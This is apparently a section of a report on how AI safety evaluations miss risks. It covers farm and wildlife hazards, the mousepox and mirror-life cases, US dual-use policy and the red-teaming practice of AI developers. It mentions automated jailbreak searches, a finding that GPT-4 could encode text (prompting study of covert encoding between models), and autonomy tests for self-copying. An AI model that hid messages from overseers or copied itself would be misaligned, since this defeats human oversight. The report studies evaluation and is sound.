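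DARPA replied that the programme was meant to protect crops from this kind of attack. A spokesman told Defense One that managers had consulted regulators, ethicists and policymakers, and that the researchers would build in safeguards. Choi and Borenstein (2018), in *Scientists*, report that the State Department said the project was peaceful and did not violate the convention.

Outside experts disagreed. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University, who later worked on the paper by Pannu and colleagues, said that the researchers were developing the technology to protect crops but acknowledged that others could misuse it. Fred Gould, an entomologist at North Carolina State, told Choi and Borenstein that the chance of it working was "pretty close to zero". This was a serious objection to the programme as farm research but a weaker answer to the critics, who believed that a weapon would be easier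 to make than a tool for protecting crops.

DARPA and its critics agreed on most of the facts, but DARPA asked people to judge the research by its purpose and precautions, while the critics judged it by what someone else could do with the results and what other governments would think. Dangerous-capability evaluations are closer to the critics' approach, since they measure what a model can do regardless of what its developer intended. But they don't measure how a project looks to a rival government, which was the critics' main concern.

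DARPA now describes its *Insect Allies* programme as complete. On the programme's web page, it refers to "mounting technical breakthroughs" and says that all the work took place in closed facilities and that it funded no open release. The page gives no final results, so it is hard to tell how well the technology worked or whether the criticism changed anything.

### Talking to animals

Research on animal communication also has benchmarks. In 2022 Hagiwara and colleagues at the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that applies AI to animal communication, released BEANS, a set of 12 datasets of sounds from birds, mammals, frogs and insects. It tests whether a program can detect a sound in a recording and classify it, for example by species. This helps with counting wildlife, but a program can recognise a call without being able to interpret it.

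Yovel and Rechavi (2023) argue in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* that to really communicate with an animal, a machine would have to use the animal's own signals in several different situations, and the animal would have to respond as it does to its own species. They doubt that AI alone can achieve this, partly because people can't easily find out what an animal means.

Playing sounds to animals is much easier than understanding them, and biologists have done it for decades. In Alaska in 2021, McCowan and colleagues played a recorded contact call to a humpback whale, which approached their boat and answered for about 20 minutes. Observers of its behaviour divided the encounter into phases of engagement, agitation and disengagement. One whale is weak evidence, but its agitation is a reason for care. The researchers used only one real call, whereas AI can now generate new ones. Aza Raskin,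 a co-founder of the Earth Species Project, has warned that artificial humpback song could spread from whale to whale and disrupt a culture much older than ours. The late Karen Bakker, who wrote about digital listening to nature, worried that people might use such technology to manipulate wild species rather than understand them.

Lawyers have written more about the possible benefits. *What If We Understood What Animals Are Saying?* (Rodríguez-Garavito, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of sperm whales to argue that AI-assisted research could support stronger legal protection, including protection from ocean noise. The same research could also disturb animals at sea.

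*What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs et al., 2025) introduced AnimalHarmBench, a public benchmark of 4,350 questions about how to treat animals. A language model judges whether each answer is likely to increase or reduce the risk of harm to animals. Leading models' scores differed significantly. The benchmark measures the attitude and advice in a model's answers, but not whether the model gives someone an ability they lacked before.

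### Where the rare animals are

Ecologists have argued about a more familiar information hazard, the locations of rare species, which both conservationists and poachers need to know. *Scientific description can imperil species* (Stuart et al., 2006) reported that collectors had devastated wild populations of a turtle and a gecko soon after scientists described the two species.

Lindenmayer and Scheele (2017), in *Do not publish*, urged ecologists to stop publishing precise locations of rare and endangered species when the information could lead people to them. This went against a strong movement towards open data in science. Lowe and colleagues replied the same year, in *Publish openly but responsibly*, that secrecy can also do harm. A planner who doesn't know that a rare lizard lives in a field, for example, may approve a road through it. Lowe and colleagues also pointed out that public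 databases can already blur or withhold sensitive locations while sharing everything else.

Both sides accepted that some details should stay private, so much of the disagreement was about whether to publish by default. Tulloch and colleagues (2018) then proposed a decision tree in which researchers ask whether publication would endanger the species, what good it would do, and whether hiding some details would be enough. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide what a model should refuse to answer, but these ecologists were writing about databases and journals, and they did not measure how much a language model would help a poacher.

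### Why there may be no tests

The tests may be missing because these fields pose little severe risk. George's testimony includes an estimate that the arrival of a single foreign pig disease could cost the US pork industry $15 billion in two years and perhaps $50 billion in the long run. Both figures are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A loss of $200 billion would be about 13% of the roughly $1.5 trillion that all US food, farming and related industries contributed to the economy in 2023. Marty Vanier of Kansas State University, another witness at the hearing, said the major recent outbreaks had come from natural causes such as migrating birds. Biology is also already on the developers' lists, so some of their tests may reveal abilities that matter for crops and livestock.

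This explanation depends heavily on the threshold. The $15 billion estimate is 15 times the amount in California's law, although a case would also have to meet the law's other conditions. The estimate leaves out any deaths from food shortages, which would count under OpenAI's definition. It also concerns a disease arriving by itself, so it does not measure whether a model would make such an event more likely.

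The other explanation is that nobody has looked. OpenAI published its reasons for moving nuclear weapons off its tracked list, so others can dispute them. No developer appears to have published similar reasoning about agriculture. People who build agricultural benchmarks want to help farmers, while those who build biological weapons tests mostly have human disease in mind, so each group could easily leave agricultural risks to the other. Developers or governments may instead have considered these risks privately.

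The possible losses in agriculture appear large enough to deserve a written assessment, and specialists have been asking for more attention to the subject for years. But no public measurement shows that AI models increase the risk, and the lack of a test is not evidence of either safety or danger.

Animal behaviour is different because most of the harms that scholars describe fall on animals and ecosystems. OpenAI's definition counts only harm to people and economic loss, so the extinction of a whale species would count only to the extent that it cost money. A developer could therefore examine the field carefully and still have no reason to test it. The EU's code mentions non-human welfare, but a signatory that considered the whales' extinction would still have to show that it significantly affected the European market.

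## Two findings that surprised researchers: mousepox and mirror life

Lists of dangerous domains usually start from harms that specialists already worry about. In two cases, biologists concluded that a line of work was far more dangerous than most people in their field had assumed. Australian scientists learned this from a mousepox experiment they had already carried out. A quarter-century later, an international group reached a similar conclusion about mirror life by analysis alone, at least a decade before anyone was likely to be able to make it.

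### A pest-control project

*Designer Bugs* (Cohen, 2002) reports that Australia has a plague of mice about every four years, and that each one costs the grain industry roughly $75 million. Ron Jackson, a virologist at a pest-control research centre in Canberra, and Ian Ramshaw, an immunologist, hoped to make wild mice infertile with an engineered form of mousepox, a virus that doesn't harm people. In 1998, one version of the virus killed the mice instead, including many vaccinated ones. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, the two scientists immediately wondered what their result meant for the smallpox vaccine.

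The researchers had considered something like this beforehand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* describes how two committees reviewed the project before it began, one at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and one that advised the Australian government on genetic work. The researchers told both committees that the virus might kill the mice, but that this was unlikely because earlier test mice had resisted mousepox. According to Jackson, neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. Jackson later pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in related work.

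The possibility was in the proposal, and some of the evidence for it was in the published literature. The committees checked whether the work was safe for people and the environment near the laboratory, and they were probably right about that. They don't seem to have asked what the unlikely result would mean if it happened and other people read about it.

Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford University, led a 1997 study of how molecular biology might help someone make new biological weapons. The study was for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security, and critics dismissed it as futuristic. Block told Cohen that he was "enormously relieved" by the mousepox result, because people had needed at least one real example before they would act. His general forecast had been public for about two years when the mousepox paper appeared, but it had persuaded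 fewer people than the experiment did.

### The decision to publish

Jackson and Ramshaw were unsure whether to publish. They consulted colleagues and two leading authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The head of CSIRO contacted the Australian government, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists, had no objection because the work did not violate the Biological Weapons Convention. A pest-control project could easily meet that standard, and legal research can still be unwise to publish.

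The scientists submitted the paper to the *Journal of Virology* in July 2000, and it appeared in February 2001. The journal's reviewers and editors expressed no concern about misuse, but the press did. Ramshaw had mentioned the paper to *New Scientist* during an interview about something else, and Jackson believes that the magazine's article sensationalised it. Interest rose again that October, when someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, as saying that scientists need to know what their discoveries could do, but that telling them also tells "the unscrupulous".

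Some critics thought the journal should have removed the description of methods, and others thought it should have rejected the paper. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), another group at the scientists' own institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. This objection is the most interesting because it concerns the stage at which the scientists would have lost the least by stopping.

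Others used the same premise to defend the paper. A committee of the US National Research Council, in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), agreed that scientists could have predicted the increased virulence, and added that the techniques were already widely available. The paper therefore gave a malicious reader little help, but it showed everyone else that vaccination might not be enough, so they could start preparing other defences. The committee also noted that the work took place outside the United States and could have appeared in a foreign journal, so an American rule would not have stopped it.

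Lewis and colleagues are less comfortable with publication. They accept that the paper raised the alarm, and report that some experts credit it with prompting work on smallpox drugs. But because the worst outcome would be a catastrophe for civilisation, they think the arguments for disclosure may need to be stronger than usual. The disagreement is mostly about how much the paper added to what was already published. If the committee is right that it added very little, the size of the possible catastrophe matters much less.

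Annabelle Duncan, a senior scientist at CSIRO who had helped lead a UN team investigating Iraq's biological weapons, preferred open debate to formal review. She told Physiology News that ethical review on a wide scale could easily become politicised.

### Seven experiments of concern

The mousepox study was the first of three recent cases that the National Research Council's committee examined. The committee had to decide whether existing rules could prevent the misuse of biological research, and it found that they could not. The rules on genetic engineering were designed to protect laboratory workers and their surroundings. No national or international body had the authority to weigh an experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before it began.

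The National Research Council proposed such a review for seven classes of experiments on microbes, which it called experiments of concern. It wanted to build on an existing system. Researchers would state on a form they already filled in whether their project fell into one of the classes, and a local biosafety committee would consider it. These committees, about 400 of which were registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, would send difficult cases to a national committee. Scientific journals would review papers voluntarily, and a new advisory board would keep the seven classes up to date.

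The committee first recommended that professional societies teach life scientists about weapons questions. Most life scientists had had little to do with these questions since the early 1970s, when the Biological Weapons Convention was negotiated. The drug designers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals hadn't thought about misuse until 2020, which suggests that the teaching did not reach everyone.

The committee deliberately covered only microbes and their products, which it considered the most imminent threat, and tried "to avoid improbable scenarios". It expected the list would have to grow. The narrow scope was sensible for a system that hundreds of local committees would have to run, but a list limited to what experts find plausible will leave out dangers they don't expect.

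### Listing agents and listing effects

Regulators can decide which biological research needs special oversight by listing agents, meaning particular organisms and toxins, or by listing effects, meaning things an experiment might do to any organism. US laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register if they held certain "select agents". The seven classes were based on effects instead.

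A list of agents is easy to apply because a laboratory either has a listed organism or doesn't. The list fails when somebody makes an unlisted organism more dangerous, or learns something from a harmless organism that applies to a dangerous one. Someone drawing up a list to protect people would have had little reason to include mousepox, for example.

A reviewer using a list of effects would have easily flagged the mousepox result, because the first of the seven classes is work that shows how to make a human or animal vaccine ineffective. The proposal would have been harder to flag, because the reviewer would have had to predict the effect before the experiment happened, and the people who knew most about the experiment thought the harmful outcome unlikely.

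The US government later combined the two approaches and kept the weaknesses of both. Lewis and colleagues explain that, under the dual-use policies it adopted from 2012, research needed special oversight only if it both involved an agent from a subset of the select agents and belonged to one of the seven classes. A repeat of the mousepox study would not have needed oversight under these policies, because mousepox was not a listed agent. Lewis and colleagues accept that regulators need clear lines, but they want scientists to treat both kinds of list as prompts for caution and to stay alert to work that falls outside them.

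Three years after the first of those policies, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) judged in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the idea of dual use had failed to mark out research that needs extra scrutiny. They wrote that people had largely ignored the idea until 2011, when a dispute began over two bird flu studies. The advisory board that the 2004 report had called for recommended against publishing the studies, and governments, the World Health Organization and influenza researchers then argued about them at length. The scientists had already finished the experiments by then, as Jackson and Ramshaw had.

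### US policy since 2024

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that merged the dual-use rules with those on research that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get details of the risky projects. Another expert welcomed the policy's emphasis on the risks to plants and animals.

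The 2024 policy did not take effect on 6 May 2025 as planned, although universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump's White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. They missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

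The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all the earlier dual-use policies. It bars federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The government describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, which is true of agents, since the policy covers almost any organism or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food or natural resources. But the policy still relies on a list of seven effects, most of which resemble the seven from 2004.

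| Effect | 2004 report | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining vaccines | Yes | Yes, along with other immune protection |
| Resisting treatment | Yes | Yes, in medicine or farming |
| Evading detection | Yes | Yes, combined with resisting treatment |
| Causing more harm | Yes | Yes, including any creation of mirror organisms |
| Spreading more easily | Yes | Yes |
| Infecting different hosts | Yes | Yes |
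| Turning an agent into a weapon | Yes | No separate entry |
| Making hosts more susceptible | No separate entry | Yes |
| Recreating an extinct or eradicated agent | No separate entry | Yes |

The funding ban covers research only if it could also have serious consequences for society. These include damage to agriculture and the environment as well as public health, so American biologists now have to consider fields that AI developers' frameworks don't list separately. An information hazard can count too.

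It isn't clear whether the 2026 rules would have required an independent panel to review the mousepox proposal. They require this review if relevant experts would expect one of the listed effects with "non-trivial likelihood", but they exclude effects that are technically possible but "highly unlikely". Jackson and Ramshaw's forecast could have fit either description. The rules are much more definite about what scientists must do after an unexpected result. A federally funded scientist who sees one of these effects, and thinks it may meet the definition, must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

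Scientists' main complaint is vagueness. Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 version for its clarity, said that officials could apply the new one in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's warning that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. These complaints arise partly because the new version drops the list of agents where scientists could look up an organism, so a panel now has to make a judgement.

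The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to create the independent panel and until mid-November to publish guidance. Research institutions had until mid-January 2027 to establish their own review bodies. NIH said in a notice dated 28 July 2026, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that research it had already flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. The select-agent rules also remain in force, so the government still uses a list of agents to decide who may hold them.

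The ban exempts purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government has designated as a concern. The White House is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

### The warning about mirror life

Mirror organisms are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Scientists fear that immune systems would largely fail to recognise them. Some researchers had begun working towards creating them, out of curiosity and because mirror-image molecules might be useful in medicine.

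*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), published in *Science* by 38 scientists in December 2024, recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The group included some of the best-known synthetic biologists, such as George Church and Craig Venter, as well as Thomas Inglesby and Jaspreet Pannu, who later wrote about dangerous capabilities in biological AI models. Some members had spent years working towards the technology they now opposed, according to Think Global Health, where two of them looked back on the decision.

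The group grew out of informal conversations during 2023 and 2024, when Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist, discussed mirror cells with specialists in biosafety, immunology and ecology. The specialists had not given mirror cells much thought because they considered them science fiction. The people who knew that such cells might become feasible didn't know enough immunology to be worried, and Adamala herself had assumed that an immune system would find some way to detect any invader.

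Others had written about the danger before, but nobody had analysed it thoroughly until the group produced a technical report of about 300 pages, published alongside the article. The group's members covered human, animal and plant immunity, ecology, evolution, biosecurity and synthetic biology, so someone who knew the subject had to accept each part of the argument. Adamala and colleagues write that most of them were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than agreement among people who had been worried from the start, though it doesn't prove them right. Members who had hoped to build mirror life also had a reason to look for mistakes.

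They kept their recommendations fairly narrow. They asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror bacteria, and asked governments to consider controls on some of the technologies needed to make them. They wanted no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules for other purposes, and thought most work on synthetic cells should continue. They also suggested studying detection and defences without building a mirror organism.

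### Objections and responses

The argument's main weakness is that nobody can test it directly, because no mirror bacterium exists. The group instead reasoned from experiments on mirror molecules and from general knowledge of immunity and ecology. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they cannot rule out the worst case, in which lethal infections spread through many species, including humans. Later writers are sometimes less careful. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, a feature in the Royal Society of Biology's magazine, summarises the warning as being about "an existential risk to humanity".

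The technology is also far from ready. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard, and quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and member of the group, as unsure which it will be. The group sees the long delay as an advantage, because people can change direction before careers, companies and military programmes depend on the work. Stanford University (2024), where four of the 38 worked, likewise said that mirror organisms were not imminent and presented the report as a case for never pursuing them.

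A third objection is that scientists could make mirror bacteria safely by designing them to survive only in a laboratory or by preparing treatments in advance. Adamala and colleagues answered that accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, that another team could make a version without the safeguards, and that no treatment could protect whole ecosystems.

The case against creating mirror organisms depends heavily on their benefits, which the group thought were small. Chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without a mirror organism, so little is lost by not creating one, and even an uncertain danger justifies that choice. A critic who expected large and unique benefits could accept the whole risk analysis and still want to continue. The mousepox scientists, by contrast, were trying to solve a problem that already cost farmers a great deal of money.

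The warning began a broader discussion, as the group had intended. Several of its members planned meetings during 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, where other scientists could scrutinise the findings. The most concrete government response came in July 2026, when the United States added creating mirror organisms to its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The addition is in a footnote, and the ban applies to federally funded work, so private laboratories without federal money are exempt. The government is considering wider rules.

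### When the warning is itself a risk

Both groups had to consider whether telling people about a danger would make it worse, which is the problem of information hazards. Lewis and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers true information that causes harm directly or enables someone to cause it. Correcting false information usually reduces the harm it does, but an information hazard is accurate, so there is nothing to correct.

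A warning can be hazardous even if it contains no instructions. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the 1920s, Japan concluded that these weapons must be useful and began developing its own. Al-Qaeda started a biological weapons programme after noticing how worried the United States was about bioterrorism. Both came to see the weapons as worth pursuing, though neither had been taught how to make them. This risk is the best argument for keeping a warning private, and it applies even to a carefully edited paper.

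Secrecy also has drawbacks. In 2013 researchers reported a new form of a toxin that they believed existing treatments could not counter, and they withheld its genetic sequence, so fewer laboratories could look for a treatment or check the claim. When others eventually obtained samples, their results contradicted the original finding. Secrecy can also leave well-meaning scientists unaware that their work is dangerous. The Australian government argued for publishing the mousepox study because another team might otherwise have made the same change to a more contagious virus without realising what could happen.

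Lewis and colleagues think the choice depends partly on who is likely to misuse the information, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a simple trade-off between openness and secrecy. Sharing a finding does less harm if the only plausible culprits are a few sophisticated states that could easily make it themselves. If many unskilled people might try to misuse it, even an easy finding can remove an obstacle that would have stopped most of them. They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is much more useful when it is the last one needed than when most of the others are still missing.

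On this reasoning, the mirror-life warning was safer to publish than the mousepox paper. Most of the other information needed to apply the mousepox result was already public, whereas creating a mirror organism would take large investments and major scientific advances. A malicious reader in 2024 could do almost nothing with the warning, while funders and scientists could act on it immediately. The balance may change, since the article will still be available when better technology makes the remaining steps easier.

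The group could instead have approached the few relevant laboratories and funders privately, which would have drawn less attention to the idea. But a private agreement would not have bound newcomers who had never heard of it, and fewer experts could have checked the reasoning. There are also intermediate options, such as publishing the conclusion without the details, as the drug designers did in 2022. Lewis and colleagues recommend the form of disclosure that helps defenders most relative to attackers.

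### Who noticed, and how early

| | Mousepox | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| Who recognised the danger | The scientists who did the experiment | Specialists from several fields, including people working towards the technology |
| When | After the result, about three years before publication | At least a decade before anyone could create it |
| Main evidence | An experiment | Analysis of existing research |
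| Why a list of agents would miss it | The virus was harmless to people | The organism doesn't exist |
| Why a list of effects might miss it | The scientists thought the effect unlikely | Few people knew enough to predict the effect |

In both cases the people closest to the work raised the alarm without being prompted by an official list. They risked losing funding or reputation by saying that their own project might be dangerous. A system that relies on such honesty presumably shouldn't punish it. The 2026 US policy partly does the opposite, since scientists who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose federal funding for up to five years. That gives them a strong reason to report what they notice, but it could also discourage them from doing unusual experiments.

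Of the two kinds of list, a list of effects is better for catching surprises, but someone still has to know enough to predict the effect. The 2004 classes included work that makes a harmless microbe harmful, which arguably covers mirror bacteria. This made little difference for twenty years, because few people had combined the necessary immunology and synthetic biology. Once a group had done so, the US government added mirror organisms to its policy by name, even though it had just announced a move away from lists.

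AI developers' lists mostly fall between those that name things, such as agents, and those that describe effects. "Chemistry" names a field, while OpenAI's High threshold describes an effect, meaningful help to novices. A developer that consulted specialists only in the fields it already listed would probably have missed the danger of mirror life in 2022, when immunologists thought it was science fiction and synthetic biologists were not worried about immunity.

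## What outside experts can find when they test a model

The danger of mirror life became clear only after a synthetic biologist talked to immunologists and ecologists. AI developers also consult people from other fields, often through expert red teaming. Red teaming seems a promising way to find harms that nobody listed, because the testers can pursue whatever strikes them as odd. Its success depends largely on whom the developer invites and what it asks them to look for.

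### How OpenAI organises outside testing

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a round of testing, which it calls a campaign.

OpenAI's staff first decide which areas matter most, based on early test results, abilities they expect the model to have gained, past problems and likely uses. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis about who might harm whom. OpenAI then recruits outside experts for those areas. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, and for DALL-E 3 to misinformation and bias in images. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), outsiders join after the first priorities are set, to "refine or expand the focus".

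Next, OpenAI chooses which version of the model the testers will see. An early version without safeguards best shows them what the model can do, and Ahmad and colleagues consider it useful for open-ended searches for new risks, but some findings will be out of date by release. A later version is better for checking whether the safeguards work.

The interface also affects what testers find. With programming access, they can send large numbers of requests automatically. The consumer product gives them the same experience as a customer and encourages them to explore. OpenAI also has a specialised platform that shows several answers side by side and asks set questions about them, which produces tidier data but steers testers towards particular tasks.

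When OpenAI wants to learn about new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. In more structured campaigns, it specifies the domains, the threat models and the format of the findings. A typical finding includes the conversation, a risk category, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for that rating.

Afterwards, OpenAI's staff check whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. An unfamiliar harm could become a new risk area at this stage, but only if the staff think it should.

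OpenAI also turns some findings into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many requests similar to the testers' own. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten the ones that broke the rules. OpenAI can run a test like this on every later model without bringing the specialists back. It still reuses findings this way. In September 2026, it compared GPT-6 Astra with an older model on difficult requests drawn from real use and from human red teaming.

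### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the release, and engaged more than 50. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists their main fields as fairness, alignment research, industry trust and safety, misinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose these fields partly because of risks people had already observed in language models, and partly because users were becoming interested in these fields.

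OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had a university education or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its way of finding them probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". A company that recruits experts in fields already known to pose risks, such as chemistry, will mostly learn about those fields.

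OpenAI recruited outside testers from a wider range of fields for its next major model, GPT-4o. More than 100 people took part, and the *GPT-4o System Card* describes the aim as "exploratory discovery" of additional risks. OpenAI says the testers' self-reported fields included physics, anthropology, sociology, finance and child safety. None of these was among the main fields for GPT-4.

Ahmad and colleagues also give an illustrative list of 16 areas that a campaign might cover. One is "natural sciences", and testers are to ask where the model's abilities meaningfully change the risks. That area is broad enough to include ecology or crop science, but someone at OpenAI would still have to think of inviting experts in those fields.

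### Two programmes in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes a more tightly defined exercise, in which panels of specialists and non-specialists tested how far the model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. They generally used an early version without trained refusals, and gave it web search and research tools. Anthropic has since released version 5.2.

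The experts rated uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert in either field gave the model a 4. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while another called it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0.

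With so few chemists, replacing one of them could change the result a lot. Their ratings also matter to the company's conclusions. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence from outside the company, found that Anthropic relied mostly on human red teaming to judge that the model falls short of its higher threshold. The testers may have disagreed because they used the model differently. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

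Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five biologists with doctorates each spent 16 hours working with a language-model expert on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The plant-disease teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best microbiologist team beat one of the plant-disease teams on every measure.

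Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so this is their opinion about uplift rather than a measurement. The exercise is one of the few published tests by a developer that touch on farming. Anthropic used it to test whether generalists with a model can replace scarce experts, which matters for its chemical and biological thresholds. The exercise did not assess risks to agriculture.

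SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models before release, combines fixed benchmarks with manual exploration. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio's specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Its staff could follow up on anything they noticed within biology.

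Both programmes allow some open-ended exploration, but within a subject the developer had already chosen. They are good at showing whether a listed danger has grown. An expert could presumably report something outside that subject, but would find it only by chance.

### What outside testers have changed

Few public records show outside experts causing a developer to add a risk area, and none appears to involve a new physical domain. The documented cases led to new tests or repairs:

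| Model | What outside testers found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | The model could encode and decode text | Studied whether one model could decode what another had encoded |
| DALL-E 3 | Weak safeguards against misleading, sexual and self-harm images | Built automated tests for some of these |
| GPT-4o | The model sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident | Added safeguards and a test |
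| GPT-6.2 Astra | An early version rarely refused one set of biosecurity requests when the outer classifiers were off | Supplied a version that refused them |

The GPT-4o case comes closest to a surprise. The model's ability to speak was new, and testers found that it created a risk of fraud and impersonation, though that is well short of severe harm.

OpenAI worked with an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, to test GPT-4 for autonomy, including whether it could copy itself and gather resources. They found that it probably could not. Nine months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI included autonomy in its first list of tracked risks. The outside test may have influenced that decision. But OpenAI had helped arrange the test, so it already had the risk in mind, and it attributed the list to its own search for a minimal set of tripwires.

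Developers publish only selected examples, and an expert's private remark could have shaped a list of domains without leaving any trace. Or the experts may have looked properly and found no severe risk outside the listed domains. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, because a testing campaign that finds no new domain usually has nothing to report about one.

### Why a list does not reveal its own gaps

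Developers increasingly use programs to probe their models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. Several studies have found that automated red teaming discovers more weaknesses than people do, at lower cost. Some readers have concluded that human testers are becoming unnecessary.

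Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts the finding but rejects the conclusion. Gaikwad argues that whoever builds a benchmark decides which harms, attacks and settings to include, and that these choices reflect what the builders know, which at present is mostly the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions. A test built from such a list rarely turns up a harm that the list omits. Automation doesn't fix this, because a program that searches the list more thoroughly still can't detect that an entry is missing.

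Suppose a school inspects its building every year with a checklist that doesn't mention the roof. A faster inspector will finish sooner, and a more careful one will find more faults in the doors and windows, but neither will report a leaking roof if the job is only to complete the checklist.

Gaikwad calls the missing part the threat-model coverage gap and proposes two separate scores for testers. The first measures how efficiently they search a stated list of harms, a task for which automation is the right tool. The second measures how quickly they find categories of harm that nobody had catalogued. Gaikwad also wants anyone who releases a benchmark to state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it leaves out.

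The first score is easy to define, since evaluators can count the weaknesses found per hour or per dollar. The second is much harder to define because a team could raise its score by dividing one harm into five or by adding trivial ones, and a low score might mean either that the list is nearly complete or that the testers were unimaginative. Gaikwad doesn't give a formula that would solve these problems. Even so, reporting the two activities separately would make it harder to present a thorough search of an old list as evidence that the list is complete.

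### Bank fraud and drug trials

For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system mainly by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against the cash machines of retail banks, which were then among the largest users of cryptography. The mathematical proofs were correct, but thieves seldom needed to break the mathematics. Almost all of the fraud came from faulty implementation, mistakes in how banks ran their systems, and criminals' exploitation of human procedures.

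Anderson blamed this partly on the evaluators' mathematical training, which led them to look for mathematical attacks. Later in the 1990s, researchers with other backgrounds showed that a device could leak its secret key through the time it took or the electric current it drew, or through hardware errors. According to Gaikwad, decades of improvements in automated code-breaking had produced neither idea.

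In the medical example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, at first on the grounds that this protected them. Researchers therefore collected data on doses and side effects mostly from men. Even a trial that was sound for its participants could give doctors little warning about how a drug would affect women. The FDA reversed the policy in 1993 and began expecting trials to include women.

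Gaikwad also gives the example of the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on people with light skin. In 2020 researchers reported that it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Other researchers had documented the effect in 2005, but their work had not led to a fix.

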